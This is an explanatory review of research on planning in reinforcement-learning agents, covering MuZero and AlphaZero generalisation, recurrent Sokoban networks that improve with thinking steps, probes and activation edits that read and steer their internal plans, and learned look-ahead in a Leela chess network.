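MuZero does generalise better than a comparable agent without a model, according to Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*. They used Procgen, a set of 16 video games whose levels a program generates at random. Each agent trained on 500 levels per game and then played unseen ones, with scores scaled so that 0 is the lowest possible and 1 the highest:

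| Agent | Score on unseen levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, no model | 0.36 |
| Q-learning that also learns a model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero with extra prediction training | 0.64 |

The Q-learning agents had the same network design as MuZero but chose actions directly from estimated values. Learning a model without planning with it accounts for 0.09 of MuZero's 0.14-point advantage, presumably because it improves the network's internal representations. The other 0.05 comes from using the model during training, when acting, or both. The experiment compares whole agents, so it doesn't show what search adds at test time.

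Training MuZero's network to predict its own future internal states, in addition to rewards, values and policies, raised the score by more than planning did. When Anand and colleagues trained similar agents on only ten levels, this kind of extra training made little difference, so it too depended on varied experience.

New tasks were much harder than new levels. In Meta-World, a simulated robot arm performs tasks such as pushing or picking up objects. Each new task has a new reward function, so values learned on the old tasks can be wrong even in familiar positions. After training on ten tasks, MuZero succeeded in 97.6% of attempts at those tasks and 26.5% of attempts at new ones, while Q-learning fell from 85.2% to 6.8%. After training on 45 tasks, MuZero succeeded in 17.7% of attempts at new tasks and Q-learning in 10.8%. Anand and colleagues suggest that MuZero's model learns mainly about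 situations and features that mattered in the training tasks, which may leave it too inaccurate to plan for new tasks.

### When the openings move

Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) ran the clearest test of search against outdated values in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*. They trained AlphaZero agents to cross an 8×8 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right. Two horizontal walls blocked the way, each with one opening. In training, one opening was on the left and the other on the right. At test time they moved the openings, and in the hardest case each opening switched to the opposite side.

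The network receives only the agent's coordinates, which don't show that the maze has changed. But AlphaZero's search uses the true rules of the new maze, so all the agent's errors come from its cached policy and values. In principle, a large enough search can correct them.

Standard AlphaZero failed on the mazes with both openings swapped, and larger search budgets hardly helped. The search keeps trying an opening that is now closed because moving into the wall has no penalty and leaves the agent in a position that the network still rates highly. Each simulated bump lowers the estimated value only through discounting. If the position at the old opening has a cached value of 0.6 and the alternative route has an estimated value of 0.3, then with a discount factor of 0.95 the search has to simulate 14 bumps in a row before the alternative looks better.

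Ignoring the policy prior didn't solve the problem. It improved the results on some mazes with one moved opening, but the search still relied on the old values. Tamassia and Böhmer made three changes to the search, which together they call Extra-Deep Planning:

- The search always follows the branch with the highest estimated value, with no exploration bonus and so no influence from the policy prior. This produces a deep, narrow tree.
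- After each real move, the agent keeps the part of the tree that starts from its new position, so later searches build on earlier ones.
- The search cuts off any branch that returns to a square already on the same path.

The modified agent outperformed standard AlphaZero on every test maze and solved the swapped ones even with a small search budget. Blocking repeated squares mattered most, since without it the agent's return on the swapped mazes was close to zero at every budget tested. Even with a tree of 512 nodes, the search kept planning towards the closed opening and never explored beyond the wall. Removing either of the other two changes hurt performance most at small budgets.

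Ignoring the policy prior works here, though it ruined play in Hamrick and colleagues' breadth-first search, because the maze search goes deep instead of wide. When a value is too high, the maze search follows it until it reaches the wall, then has to try another route because it can't revisit a square. Breadth-first search divides its simulations among many actions and compares their values without checking where most of those actions lead.

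The agents' models also differ in accuracy. In He and colleagues' experiments, the policy prior helped because the learned model was inaccurate away from familiar actions. In the altered mazes, the model is exact but the prior is out of date, so staying close to familiar actions is a mistake. An agent that had to learn its own model would have both an inaccurate model and an outdated prior. For example, if MuZero had trained on the original maze with only coordinates as input, its model would still place the openings where they used to be, and its search would plan a route through the new wall.

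Tamassia and Böhmer tested only small, deterministic mazes that did not change during the test. In continuous environments, an agent rarely returns to exactly the same state, so the search would need a threshold for how close two states must be to count as a repeat. If the maze did change during the test, keeping the old tree could make the agent perform worse, because the tree would contain routes that no longer exist.

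## Sokoban agents that solve more levels when given time to think

Guez and colleagues designed the DRC agent to find out whether planning could arise without components designed for it. The agent is a recurrent network that can keep computing for as long as it receives a board. It has no search to enlarge or switch off, and no learned model whose errors could lead to bad moves.

### A memory laid out like the board

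The DRC consists of ConvLSTM layers. An ordinary LSTM stores its memory as a list of numbers, and learned gates control how much old memory survives and how much new information enters. A ConvLSTM arranges this memory as a grid. In Sokoban, each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them using that square and its eight neighbours:

c ← f ⊙ c + i ⊙ tanh(input)

h = o ⊙ tanh(c)

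Here c is the memory, h is the layer's output, and f, i and o are gates with values between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. If f stays close to 1 at some square, what the network stored there lasts through many updates.

DRC(D, N) stacks D layers and runs the whole stack N times per move. Write F for one run of the stack, s for the memory and outputs of all the layers, and x for the encoded board. For N = 3, the state after a move is

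sₜ = F(F(F(sₜ₋₁, xₜ), xₜ), xₜ)

Each layer has its own weights, but every tick reuses them, so extra ticks add computation without adding parameters. After the last tick, the network turns its state into action probabilities and a value estimate. The state then carries over to the next move, so the network can continue an unfinished computation.

Each layer passes information only one square in each direction. DRC(3,3) applies nine layers in sequence per move, so a signal can cross the 8×8 playing area in a straight line in one move, but it needs three moves to follow a winding route of 20 squares. The network also has a shortcut that gives every square a summary of the whole board that contains no positions. Without the shortcut, the agent learned more slowly at first but reached the same final score.

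Guez and colleagues trained the network with the ordinary actor-critic update, which moves the policy's weights in the direction

(g − v) ∇ log π(a)

where g is the return that followed action a and v is the earlier value estimate. Nothing in this training rewards the network for predicting the next board, and no search supplies it with targets. If the network learns to plan, it does so only because planning increases its returns.

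### Better than networks built to plan

Guez and colleagues compared the DRC with general-purpose networks and with three designs with planning built into their structure. I2A simulates possible futures with a learned model, ATreeC has a network shaped like a search tree, and VIN approximates value iteration, a classic planning algorithm. The table shows the share of unseen ordinary levels each agent solved.

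| Network | Built to plan | After 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | No | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep, not recurrent) | No | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | No | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Yes | 21% | 84% |
| LSTM without a grid | No | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Yes | 1% | 57% |
| VIN | Yes | 12% | 56% |

I2A had reached 90% in its original paper, under somewhat different training conditions. VIN scored low because its network is poorly suited to the game. In a simple navigation task, which suits value iteration well, VIN solved 80% of levels after a million steps and the DRC solved 30%. After ten million steps, the DRC solved 99% and VIN 97%.

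The DRC was always trained on levels with four boxes, but it also coped with levels that had more. With seven boxes, DRC(3,3) solved 3.5 percentage points fewer levels and the smaller DRC(1,1) solved 18.5 points fewer, while I2A had solved 34 points fewer. When Guez and colleagues trained the agents on only 10,000 different levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5 points worse on new levels than on the training levels, and DRC(1,1) did 33.5 points worse.

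Explicit search still solved more of the hardest levels. A DRC(9,1) trained on medium-difficulty levels solved 80% of the hardest levels in less than 48 minutes of computing. Levin Tree Search, which used a DRC(1,1) as its policy prior, solved 94% but took ten hours.

A later replication illustrates why high scores are weak evidence of planning. In *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) trained a DRC(3,3) and a ResNet on ordinary levels for two billion steps. The DRC solved 42.8% of hard levels and the ResNet 26.2%, although the ResNet had more than twice as many parameters. But snapshots of the two networks that were equally good at ordinary levels were also about equally good at harder ones. Recurrence made the agent better at Sokoban in general but gave it no special advantage on levels that require more foresight.

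### Waiting before the first move

The thinking-step test gives a trained agent extra computation on the opening board before it moves. For DRC(3,3), five thinking steps add 15 ticks.

An agent that already solves 99% of ordinary levels has almost no room to improve, so Guez and colleagues used a medium set of harder levels. They built it by generating new levels and keeping only those that another agent failed ten times. That agent was a DRC(1,1) that solved about 95% of ordinary levels, even though they erased its memory before every move so that it could never build on earlier computation. Levels that can't be solved by reacting quickly are a good place to look for an effect of thinking time, but the effect is also much larger on them than in ordinary play. The hard set contains levels that a stronger agent, a DRC(3,3) with its memory intact, failed to solve.

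Guez and colleagues measured their gain of about 5% with five networks on the same 5,000 medium levels. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues repeated the test on a separate medium set of 50,000 levels, with pauses of up to 16 steps. Six thinking steps raised the success rate from 76.6% to 81.3%, which reduced the agent's failures by a fifth. Longer pauses brought no further improvement. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues put the 2019 gain at 4.5 percentage points, compared with 4.7 in their own test.

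Thinking also changed the outcome of many other levels:

| Without thinking | With six thinking steps | Share of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | Solved | 6.9% |
| Failed | Failed | 16.5% |
| Solved | Failed | 2.2% |
| Solved | Solved with a higher return | 19.0% |
| Solved | Solved with the same return | 50.2% |
| Solved | Solved with a lower return | 5.3% |

The agent solved 29% of the levels it had failed before, and failed 3% of those it had solved. Any disturbance to the network's state would probably cause some changes in both directions, because it can change a close decision for better or worse. The net gain is therefore a better measure of the benefit than the 6.9% of levels the agent newly solved. Among levels solved both times, the agent's results improved more than three times as often as they worsened, mostly because it took fewer moves.

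Bush and colleagues found the same effect in a DRC(3,3) that they trained separately for 250 million steps. With up to five thinking steps, it solved more levels in both a medium set and a hard set of 1,000 levels each.

They also tested two networks that divide the same amount of computation differently. DRC(9,1) runs nine layers once per move and DRC(1,9) runs one layer nine times, so five thinking steps add 45 layer updates to either. With those steps, the nine-layer network solved 5.3% more medium levels and the single-layer network solved 0.8% more. The benefit evidently depends on the network as well as the amount of extra computation. The single-layer network was also the weaker player, solving 84.9% of ordinary levels compared with 94.2% for the nine-layer network.

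### How much thinking a level needs

If the network uses the extra time to work out a solution, it should need more time on levels with longer solutions. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues tested this by finding the shortest solution to each level with A*, a standard search algorithm. On average, levels that took the agent more thinking steps to solve also took more moves to solve by the shortest route. The number of positions A* had to examine, another measure of difficulty, was only weakly related to the thinking time the agent needed. The researchers suggest that A* and the network use different rules of thumb, so a level that is hard for one isn't necessarily hard for the other.

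The smaller DRC(1,1) also solved more levels with extra time, but the additional levels it solved did not get longer as the pause lengthened. More time seems to have helped it finish plans of limited length, but not make longer ones.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also tested DRC(3,3) on collections of levels made for people, many of them larger than its training levels. On most collections where thinking helped at all, two to four steps were enough. On an easy collection of 61 levels, for example, two steps raised the number solved from 53 to 57. These results somewhat overstate the benefit, because the researchers tried many numbers of thinking steps and reported the best one for each collection. A single large level required 128 thinking steps. But the agent solved none of the 50 levels in the collection called "Sokoban", however many thinking steps it took, and it could solve one level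 after 16 or fewer steps but failed it after 32 or more.

### Pushing the first box too soon

The agent solves the extra levels mainly by avoiding hasty pushes. In one medium-difficulty level, without thinking time, the agent first pushes a box one square to the right. It then goes back for a second box, but by then it can no longer get a third one onto its target. It puts the remaining boxes in place and then mostly stands still. After six thinking steps, it starts with the second box and solves the level.

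To see whether this was typical, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues recorded when each box first reached a target. Over all levels, thinking made the agent slightly faster with every box. But on levels that the agent failed without thinking and solved after six thinking steps, the first three boxes reached their targets later with thinking than without. An agent that rushes can put three boxes on the nearest targets and leave the fourth unable to reach one, whereas a full solution often requires moving boxes out of the way first. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a LessWrong post about these experiments, describes the network as greedy by default.

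The fourth box is less informative. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues report that it reached a target earlier after thinking, while the post reports almost no change. The averages exclude boxes that never reached a target, and the last box rarely reaches one on a failed level, so the average without thinking must rest on few cases.

Acting quickly may be sensible on the levels the agent trained on. With a discount factor of 0.97, a six-step delay reduces the value of all later rewards by 17%, since 0.97⁶ is about 0.83. Each step also carries a small penalty. Pausing could help the trained agent solve at most the 0.7% of ordinary levels it fails. Waiting on every level would therefore lower its average return, unless the pause shortened the rest of the solution by nearly as many moves. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues similarly suggest that an agent with limited computing power may get more reward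 by solving most levels quickly and occasionally making one unsolvable.

In the thinking-step test, the experimenter imposes the delay and doesn't count it against the agent, so the test measures what the network can do with more time rather than what it would choose to do.

### How the effect changes during training

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues repeated the test on snapshots from the whole training run, comparing the success rate after eight thinking steps with the rate after none. The thinking steps had a strong effect within the first 70 million training steps, or 3.5% of the run. After that, the effect kept growing on hard levels but slowly declined on medium ones.

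Bush and colleagues saved their agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. They found that the benefit of thinking time emerged together with the internal plans their probes could read.

The decline on medium levels resembles that in MuZero, where training copies the results of search into the cached policy, so search adds less. Here there is no separate search to copy, but the network could still learn to recognise at once what it used to work out over several moves. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues similarly suspect that the network's heuristics improve until fewer levels need thinking, and that the agent also learns to take extra time by itself when it needs to, by walking in circles (pacing).

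However, the gain in percentage points can change even if thinking remains equally useful. A little extra skill makes the most difference when an agent solves about half of its levels, because many levels are then just out of reach. It makes less difference when almost all levels are too easy or too hard. The medium-level result, 76.6% to 81.3%, means that thinking multiplied the odds of success by about 1.33. Suppose that it had exactly this effect on every set of levels throughout training:

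| Level set and stage of training | Solved without thinking | Solved with thinking, if odds rise by 1.33 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, early (assumed rate) | 10.0% | 12.9% | 2.9 |
| Hard, 2 billion steps | 42.8% | 49.8% | 7.0 |
| Medium, 100 million steps | 47.9% | 55.0% | 7.1 |
| Medium, 2 billion steps | 76.6% | 81.3% | 4.7 |
| Ordinary, 2 billion steps | 99.3% | 99.5% | 0.2 |

Only the 4.7-point gain was measured. The other gains follow from the assumption, and they reproduce both trends, rising on hard levels and falling on medium ones, even though the network's reliance on thinking stays the same. The decline on medium levels is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the agent has replaced planning with heuristics.

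A better test would follow individual levels from one snapshot to the next. If training absorbs the results of thinking, levels that needed six thinking steps after 70 million training steps should later need none. Even then, the network might have replaced its planning with a heuristic or learned to complete the same plan in fewer ticks.

At least some trained networks still plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* traced how a trained Sokoban network builds plans outwards from boxes and goals, and the agent that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained for two billion steps still benefited from extra time to think.

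### Training with more computation

The thinking-step test gives a finished network more time. A related question is how much a network gains if it has more time throughout training. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with a simpler recurrent network that doesn't need a map-like view of its task. It applies one block to the same observation N times before each action:

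c ← f ⊙ c + (1 − f) ⊙ I

Here c is the network's memory, I is newly computed information and the gate f sets the balance between them. Policies with different values of N have the same number of parameters, but each is tested with the N it was trained with, so these experiments don't show whether a trained policy would improve with extra steps.

The 31 tasks included moving boxes on a grid, controlling simulated robots, and Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a switch also flips its neighbours. More recurrent steps generally helped, and raising their number from one to ten improved performance up to tenfold on some of the harder tasks. Performance on grid tasks often peaked at five steps, and the gains were small on robot tasks that mainly involved navigation.

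Ghugare and colleagues also compared the ten-step recurrent policy with a ResNet that had about five times as many parameters and used about twice as much computation. On a 4×5 Lights Out board, the recurrent policy succeeded 72.3% of the time and the ResNet 0.3%. The difference was smaller on the box-moving tasks, where the recurrent policy scored 98.9% against the ResNet's 82.5% on one task and 99.6% against 98.8% on another. The recurrent policy also did better on most tests with tasks longer than those in training.

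The ResNet used more computation and still did worse, so computation alone can't explain these results. Reusing the same block suits puzzles whose solution repeats one kind of operation. The type of block matters too. An LSTM block did slightly better than the new one, but repeating a ResNet block, which has no gates, did not bring the same benefits. In Sokoban, Guez and colleagues had also found that a DRC without gates trained unstably.

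More computation could help an agent either by letting it represent a better policy or by leading it to better training data, as search does in MuZero. To separate these effects, Ghugare and colleagues let one agent play the box-moving tasks while a second agent learned only from the first one's experience. The playing agent performed poorly with one recurrent step, but a second agent with five steps did far better on the same data. When they reversed the roles, the one-step agent did worse than when it collected its own data, even though it was learning from a stronger player. Most of the benefit in these tasks therefore came from what the network could compute, and little came from better exploration.

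They also estimated when in an episode computation matters most. On one box-moving task, they took a policy with five recurrent steps, let a one-step policy choose a few moves in its place, and calculated how much this reduced the return. The reduction was greatest in the first half of the episode and fell towards zero as the last boxes reached their places.

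## Plans found inside the Sokoban network

Thinking steps help the DRC solve more levels, but that alone doesn't show that the network plans, so two groups of researchers looked for plans inside trained networks, first by reading the activations and then by changing them.

### Two predictions for every square

Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent planning in Sokoban would store its plan as predictions about individual squares. They looked for predictions of the side from which the agent will next step onto a square, and of the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each prediction can be up, down, left, right or never, and it changes as the level goes on. For example, once the agent has crossed a square for the last time, the first prediction for that square should become "never".

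A probe takes the 32 numbers that a DRC layer stores at a square and computes a weighted sum for each of the five answers, with separate weights for each answer. It picks the answer with the highest sum. With only 160 weights, it can't work out a route by itself.

Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always gave this answer would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore scored the probes by macro F1. The F1 score for one answer combines precision (how often the probe is right when it gives that answer) with recall (how many of the true cases it finds), and macro F1 is the average over the five answers. A probe that always answered "never" would score below 0.2. Averaging the F1 scores that Bush and colleagues list for each answer gives these results:

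| What the probe reads | Agent's approach | Box push |
|---|---|---|
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw board, 3×3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1, one square | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Layer 3, 3×3 squares | 0.90 | 0.94 |

A probe that reads one square of the raw board predictably scores low, because its only input is whether the square holds a wall, a box, a target or the agent. Adding the eight neighbouring squares doubles the score, but a probe that reads a single square of the network's memory still scores far higher. That memory must therefore contain information about more distant parts of the board. Adding the neighbours' memory improves the score only a little, so the network stores each prediction mostly at the square it concerns.

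These scores don't yet show planning. A linear probe on the raw board is a weak baseline because it can't combine clues as even a simple heuristic might. Habits also make behaviour predictable. If an agent always pushed each box to the nearest target, its network could represent the squares along the way without comparing alternatives.

### The decoded plan during thinking steps

Together, the predictions usually form connected paths for the agent and routes from boxes to particular targets. They often contain mistakes, such as a missing arrow in the middle of a path. These mistakes are more common in the agent's path than in the boxes' routes, and the network almost always corrects them later in the level.

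If the network uses extra time to plan, the decoded plan should improve while the agent waits. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of each of 1,000 levels and applied the probes after each of the 15 ticks. The macro F1 rose over the ticks for both predictions, and it also rose in DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1).

The score measures how well the decoded plan matches what the agent later does, not how good the plan is. An agent that gradually settled on a bad plan and then followed it would produce the same rise. The plans also seem to improve, since the agent solves more levels after waiting, but the probe scores alone can't show this.

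### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the agent uses these predictions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In "Agent-Shortcut" levels, the agent can walk to the boxes by either route. In "Box-Shortcut" levels, three boxes stand next to targets and the agent can push the fourth along either route. They designed 25 levels of each type, then rotated and reflected them to get 200 of each. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

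They then edited the network's memory while the agent played, adding the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step. They also added a direction vector where the long route begins, until the agent had taken the first step or push along it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates for the probe vectors and for random vectors, with standard deviations over five probes.

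| Levels and vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Shortcut, probe vectors | 94.6% ± 0.5 | 90.1% ± 1.9 | 98.8% ± 0.0 |
| Agent-Shortcut, random vectors | 33.7% ± 32.7 | 29.8% ± 36.8 | 27.8% ± 37.9 |
| Box-Shortcut, probe vectors | 56.2% ± 1.4 | 72.7% ± 1.1 | 80.6% ± 2.4 |
| Box-Shortcut, random vectors | 31.5% ± 13.9 | 30.9% ± 25.8 | 4.1% ± 5.4 |

The success rates of the five random vectors vary widely, with a mean of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9, so at least one of them must have worked in more than two thirds of the levels. The agent has only two routes to choose from, so almost any disturbance that puts it off the short one will send it along the other. The Agent-Shortcut result of 98.8% is therefore somewhat less impressive than it looks, although all the probe vectors worked reliably, unlike the random ones.

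The Box-Shortcut result at layer 3 is better evidence, because random vectors almost never produced the long push there. The difference from random vectors is much smaller at layer 1.

Leaving out the "never" vectors made the edits less successful, especially in the Agent-Shortcut levels. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network plans where to walk largely by avoiding certain squares, and where to push boxes more by extending routes. In their examples, the plan decoded four steps after an edit also followed the long route, so the edit seems to change the plan as well as the next move.

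### Plans and the benefit of thinking

If the agent uses thinking steps to improve these plans, the benefit of thinking should appear during training at about the same time as the plans. Bush and colleagues checked this with the snapshots from the first 50 million training steps. They trained new probes for each snapshot, because the correct labels depend on how that version of the agent plays. They then tested each version on 1,000 medium-difficulty levels, with and without five thinking steps.

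Snapshots with more readable plans solved more additional levels when given time to think, and their probe scores rose more between the first and fifteenth ticks.

However, nearly every ability improves early in training, so two abilities can improve together without one depending on the other. The researchers also counted the levels that the agent solved only with the pause but did not subtract those it solved only without it, which somewhat overstates the pause's benefit.

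An experiment on the Cutoff levels connects thinking with plans more directly. In these levels, pushing the near box onto its target blocks the corridor. The fully trained agent solved none of the 200 levels when it had to move at once, but the vast majority after thinking steps. Bush and colleagues then removed the thinking steps and edited the agent's memory instead. One edit marked the target at the corridor's mouth as a square the agent would walk onto, and another marked the near box to be pushed out of the way.

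Both edits let the agent solve levels it otherwise failed. At layer 2, marking the agent's path was very successful, while marking the box's push did no better than random vectors. At layer 3, marking the push worked much better than marking the path. Adding a missing part of the plan can thus have the same effect as giving the network time to find it.

### Tests on hard levels

The shortcut levels are hand-made and simple, so the same representations may not control play in difficult ones. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested this on hard levels, which an agent can't solve greedily. They used the DRC(3,3) that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues had trained for two billion steps. Their probes for box and agent directions read all three layers at a square. They left out the first five steps of each level because the plan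 is still forming then.

The probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. An ordinary level typically takes about 30 steps to solve, so the network represents pushes far in advance.

Taufeeque and colleagues also edited the memory more carefully. Bush and colleagues had added the same vector whatever the network already represented. The new method adds only as much as is missing:

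h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

Here h is the network's activations at a square, p is the probe's vector for the desired direction and h·p is the probe's current score for it. The edit raises this score to a chosen level α. If α is 30 and the score is 22, the edit adds 8. The method also sets the scores of the other directions to zero.

The researchers then counted how often the agent acted as the edit implied:

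| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average effect | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's steps | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The agent often ignored an edit that would have made the level unsolvable, such as pushing a box against a wall when the box would later have to move away from it. For the "best case" column, Taufeeque and colleagues therefore tried all three alternative directions for each box and counted a success if any of them worked. This test is easier to pass, because three independent attempts with a 49.3% chance each would succeed at least once 87% of the time. So the 82.5% figure doesn't by itself show that the failed edits failed because they would have made the level unsolvable.

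However, the average of 49.3% may be too low, because the researchers edited only the square where the box currently stood, while the rest of the board still held the old plan. The agent also tended to return to a better plan once they stopped editing.

The other three rows illustrate why decoding information from a network isn't enough to show that the information drives the agent's behaviour. A probe can identify the next box to move with an F1 score of 74.2%, but changing that information alters the agent's behaviour only about one time in twenty. The network may work out the next box from its plan for all the boxes, in which case the edit leaves the plan unchanged. In the nine-layer DRC that Bush and colleagues studied, probes read box pushes somewhat better at layer 8 than at layer 6, but edits to those pushes worked much better at layer 6.

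The 7.1% for the agent's steps is far below the 98.8% success in Agent-Shortcut levels, but the tasks differ. In Agent-Shortcut levels, both walks lead to the same boxes, so the agent can change its path without changing its plan for the boxes. On a hard level, the next push usually determines where the agent has to walk. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same pattern in their toy levels, where editing the agent's direction determined which of two equally good paths it took but had less influence when many paths were open. They conclude that the agent follows its plan for the boxes first and uses its planned steps as a secondary guide.

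Taufeeque and colleagues also used probes to run the network on larger boards. The DRC's final layers accept only the board size used in training, but its recurrent core can process any size, so they replaced the final layers with probes that read the next action from the core. Without retraining, the modified network solved only 64 of 484 levels with boards both wider and taller than those used in training. Still, much of what the network needs to choose moves is evidently in the recurrent core.

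### A network without memory, and a game with ghosts

A ResNet carries nothing over from one move to the next, so it has to compute any plan afresh at each move. Bush and colleagues found similar predictions in a ResNet with 24 blocks. Predictions about the boxes became more accurate up to about layer 10, and predictions of the agent's path up to about layer 16, with each declining after its peak. The network may first compute where the boxes go and then how the agent gets there. Editing the first layer redirected the agent in both types of shortcut level once the researchers made the vectors four times as strong.

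Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own ResNet, and a probe on it predicted about 80% of box moves 50 steps ahead. The plan did not improve over the course of a level, as expected for a network without memory. A network therefore doesn't need recurrence to represent a long plan, although recurrence lets it keep improving one. These results also make a ResNet a poor example of an agent that only reacts, even though researchers have often used one as the baseline for the DRC.

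The evidence from other games is more limited. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, a version of the maze game that Hamrick and colleagues used. They first looked for the approach directions that had worked in Sokoban and found little sign of them. After some experimentation, they found that they could use probes to decode which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps.

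The decoded paths were connected and often led to a power pill or an edible ghost. A shorter horizon makes sense here because moving ghosts can quickly make a long plan useless. But the researchers call the results very preliminary. They chose the 16-step version after another had failed, the scores were fairly low, and they did no editing experiments.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess provides stronger evidence that plans are not unique to Sokoban. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) studied a policy network from Leela Chess Zero with its search switched off. The network is a 15-layer transformer that handles each of the 64 squares separately and exchanges information between them. It had learned to imitate the results of searches run with an earlier network.

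The researchers wanted positions where simple heuristics fail, so from 900,000 chess puzzles they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on h4 on the third move, counting each player's turn as one move. A network that looks ahead should represent h4 as important before it plays the knight to g6.

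To test this, Jenner and colleagues ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered copy with a different best move, made for instance by removing one piece. They then copied the activations of a single square from the altered run into the original one. Copying the square where the third move ends, at layer 10, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

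Some of this information travels through an attention head, a part of a transformer that passes information between positions. This head, in layer 12, often passed it from the third move's destination to the first move's. Cutting that connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections together. A probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

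These numbers apply to difficult puzzles that the network solves, many involving sacrifices. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square of the first move, and the effects are weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

Leela's cached policy can itself include look-ahead, so turning off the search in an agent like AlphaZero does not necessarily stop all its planning.

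In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns. Probes could still decode these moves, but accuracy fell for moves further ahead and was low for the seventh.

Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, chosen so that the network gave each first move a probability of about a half. Disturbing the third move of one line often made the first move of the other more likely, as one would expect if the network judges each first move partly by what follows it. The mechanism depended on the type of position. The head that Jenner and colleagues had found mattered most in lines ending in checkmate, and in some types of puzzle no single head mattered much. Cruz leaves open whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

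### When the network overrides its own look-ahead

A network can look ahead, find the right move and still play another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's output layers to the activations after each layer to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. In many chess puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. Using selection criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

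The network showed signs of look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles too. A probe could decode the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. 87% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games. When they edited layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

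Some of that improvement may have come from bolder play in general, which suits puzzles with many sacrifices. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same edit solved 62.4% of the forgotten ones, but it also solved 34.4% of those it had not previously solved at any layer.

The training targets did not cause these failures. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's targets, and on the forgotten puzzles an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. Positions like these had probably never come up in training, so the network applied a preference it had learned from more ordinary games.

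In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the wrong move the network chose. An agent that compared these cached values would have picked the correct move in those puzzles, and Leela's full engine did recover forgotten puzzles when it had enough search.

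## How the Sokoban network builds a plan, and whether this is search

A probe can read a plan from a network's activations without revealing how the network made it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues looked for the method in the weights of the DRC(3,3) network that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues had trained. They described the work in *Interpreting learned search* (2025) and published it at a conference in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They explained much of the algorithm, and researchers disagree about whether it counts as search.

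### Moves stored on a map

Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Each of these numbers, taken across all the squares, forms a map called a channel, so the network has 96 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel and found that 59 hold planned moves. They call these *path channels*. A box-down channel, for example, is highly active on the squares from which the agent will later push a box down. Of the other 37 channels, eight mark targets, boxes or the agent, eight pick out the next action, and 21 have no clear meaning.

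For each direction, the network has short-term channels for moves in roughly the next 10 steps and long-term channels for moves 10 to 50 steps away. It needs both because two boxes may cross the same square at different times. Suppose the agent will push one box right from a square and later push another box down from it. Until the first push happens, the short-term right channel suppresses the short-term down channel on that square, and a long-term channel holds the later push. After the first push, the suppression ends and the second push moves into the short-term down channel.

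To measure how much the agent depends on these channels, the researchers reset some of them at every step. They replaced the channels' stored activations with those the network would compute from the previous board alone, starting with an empty memory. This erases what the channels carried over from earlier steps but leaves their short-term computations intact.

| Channels reset | Number | Drop in solve rate |
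|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

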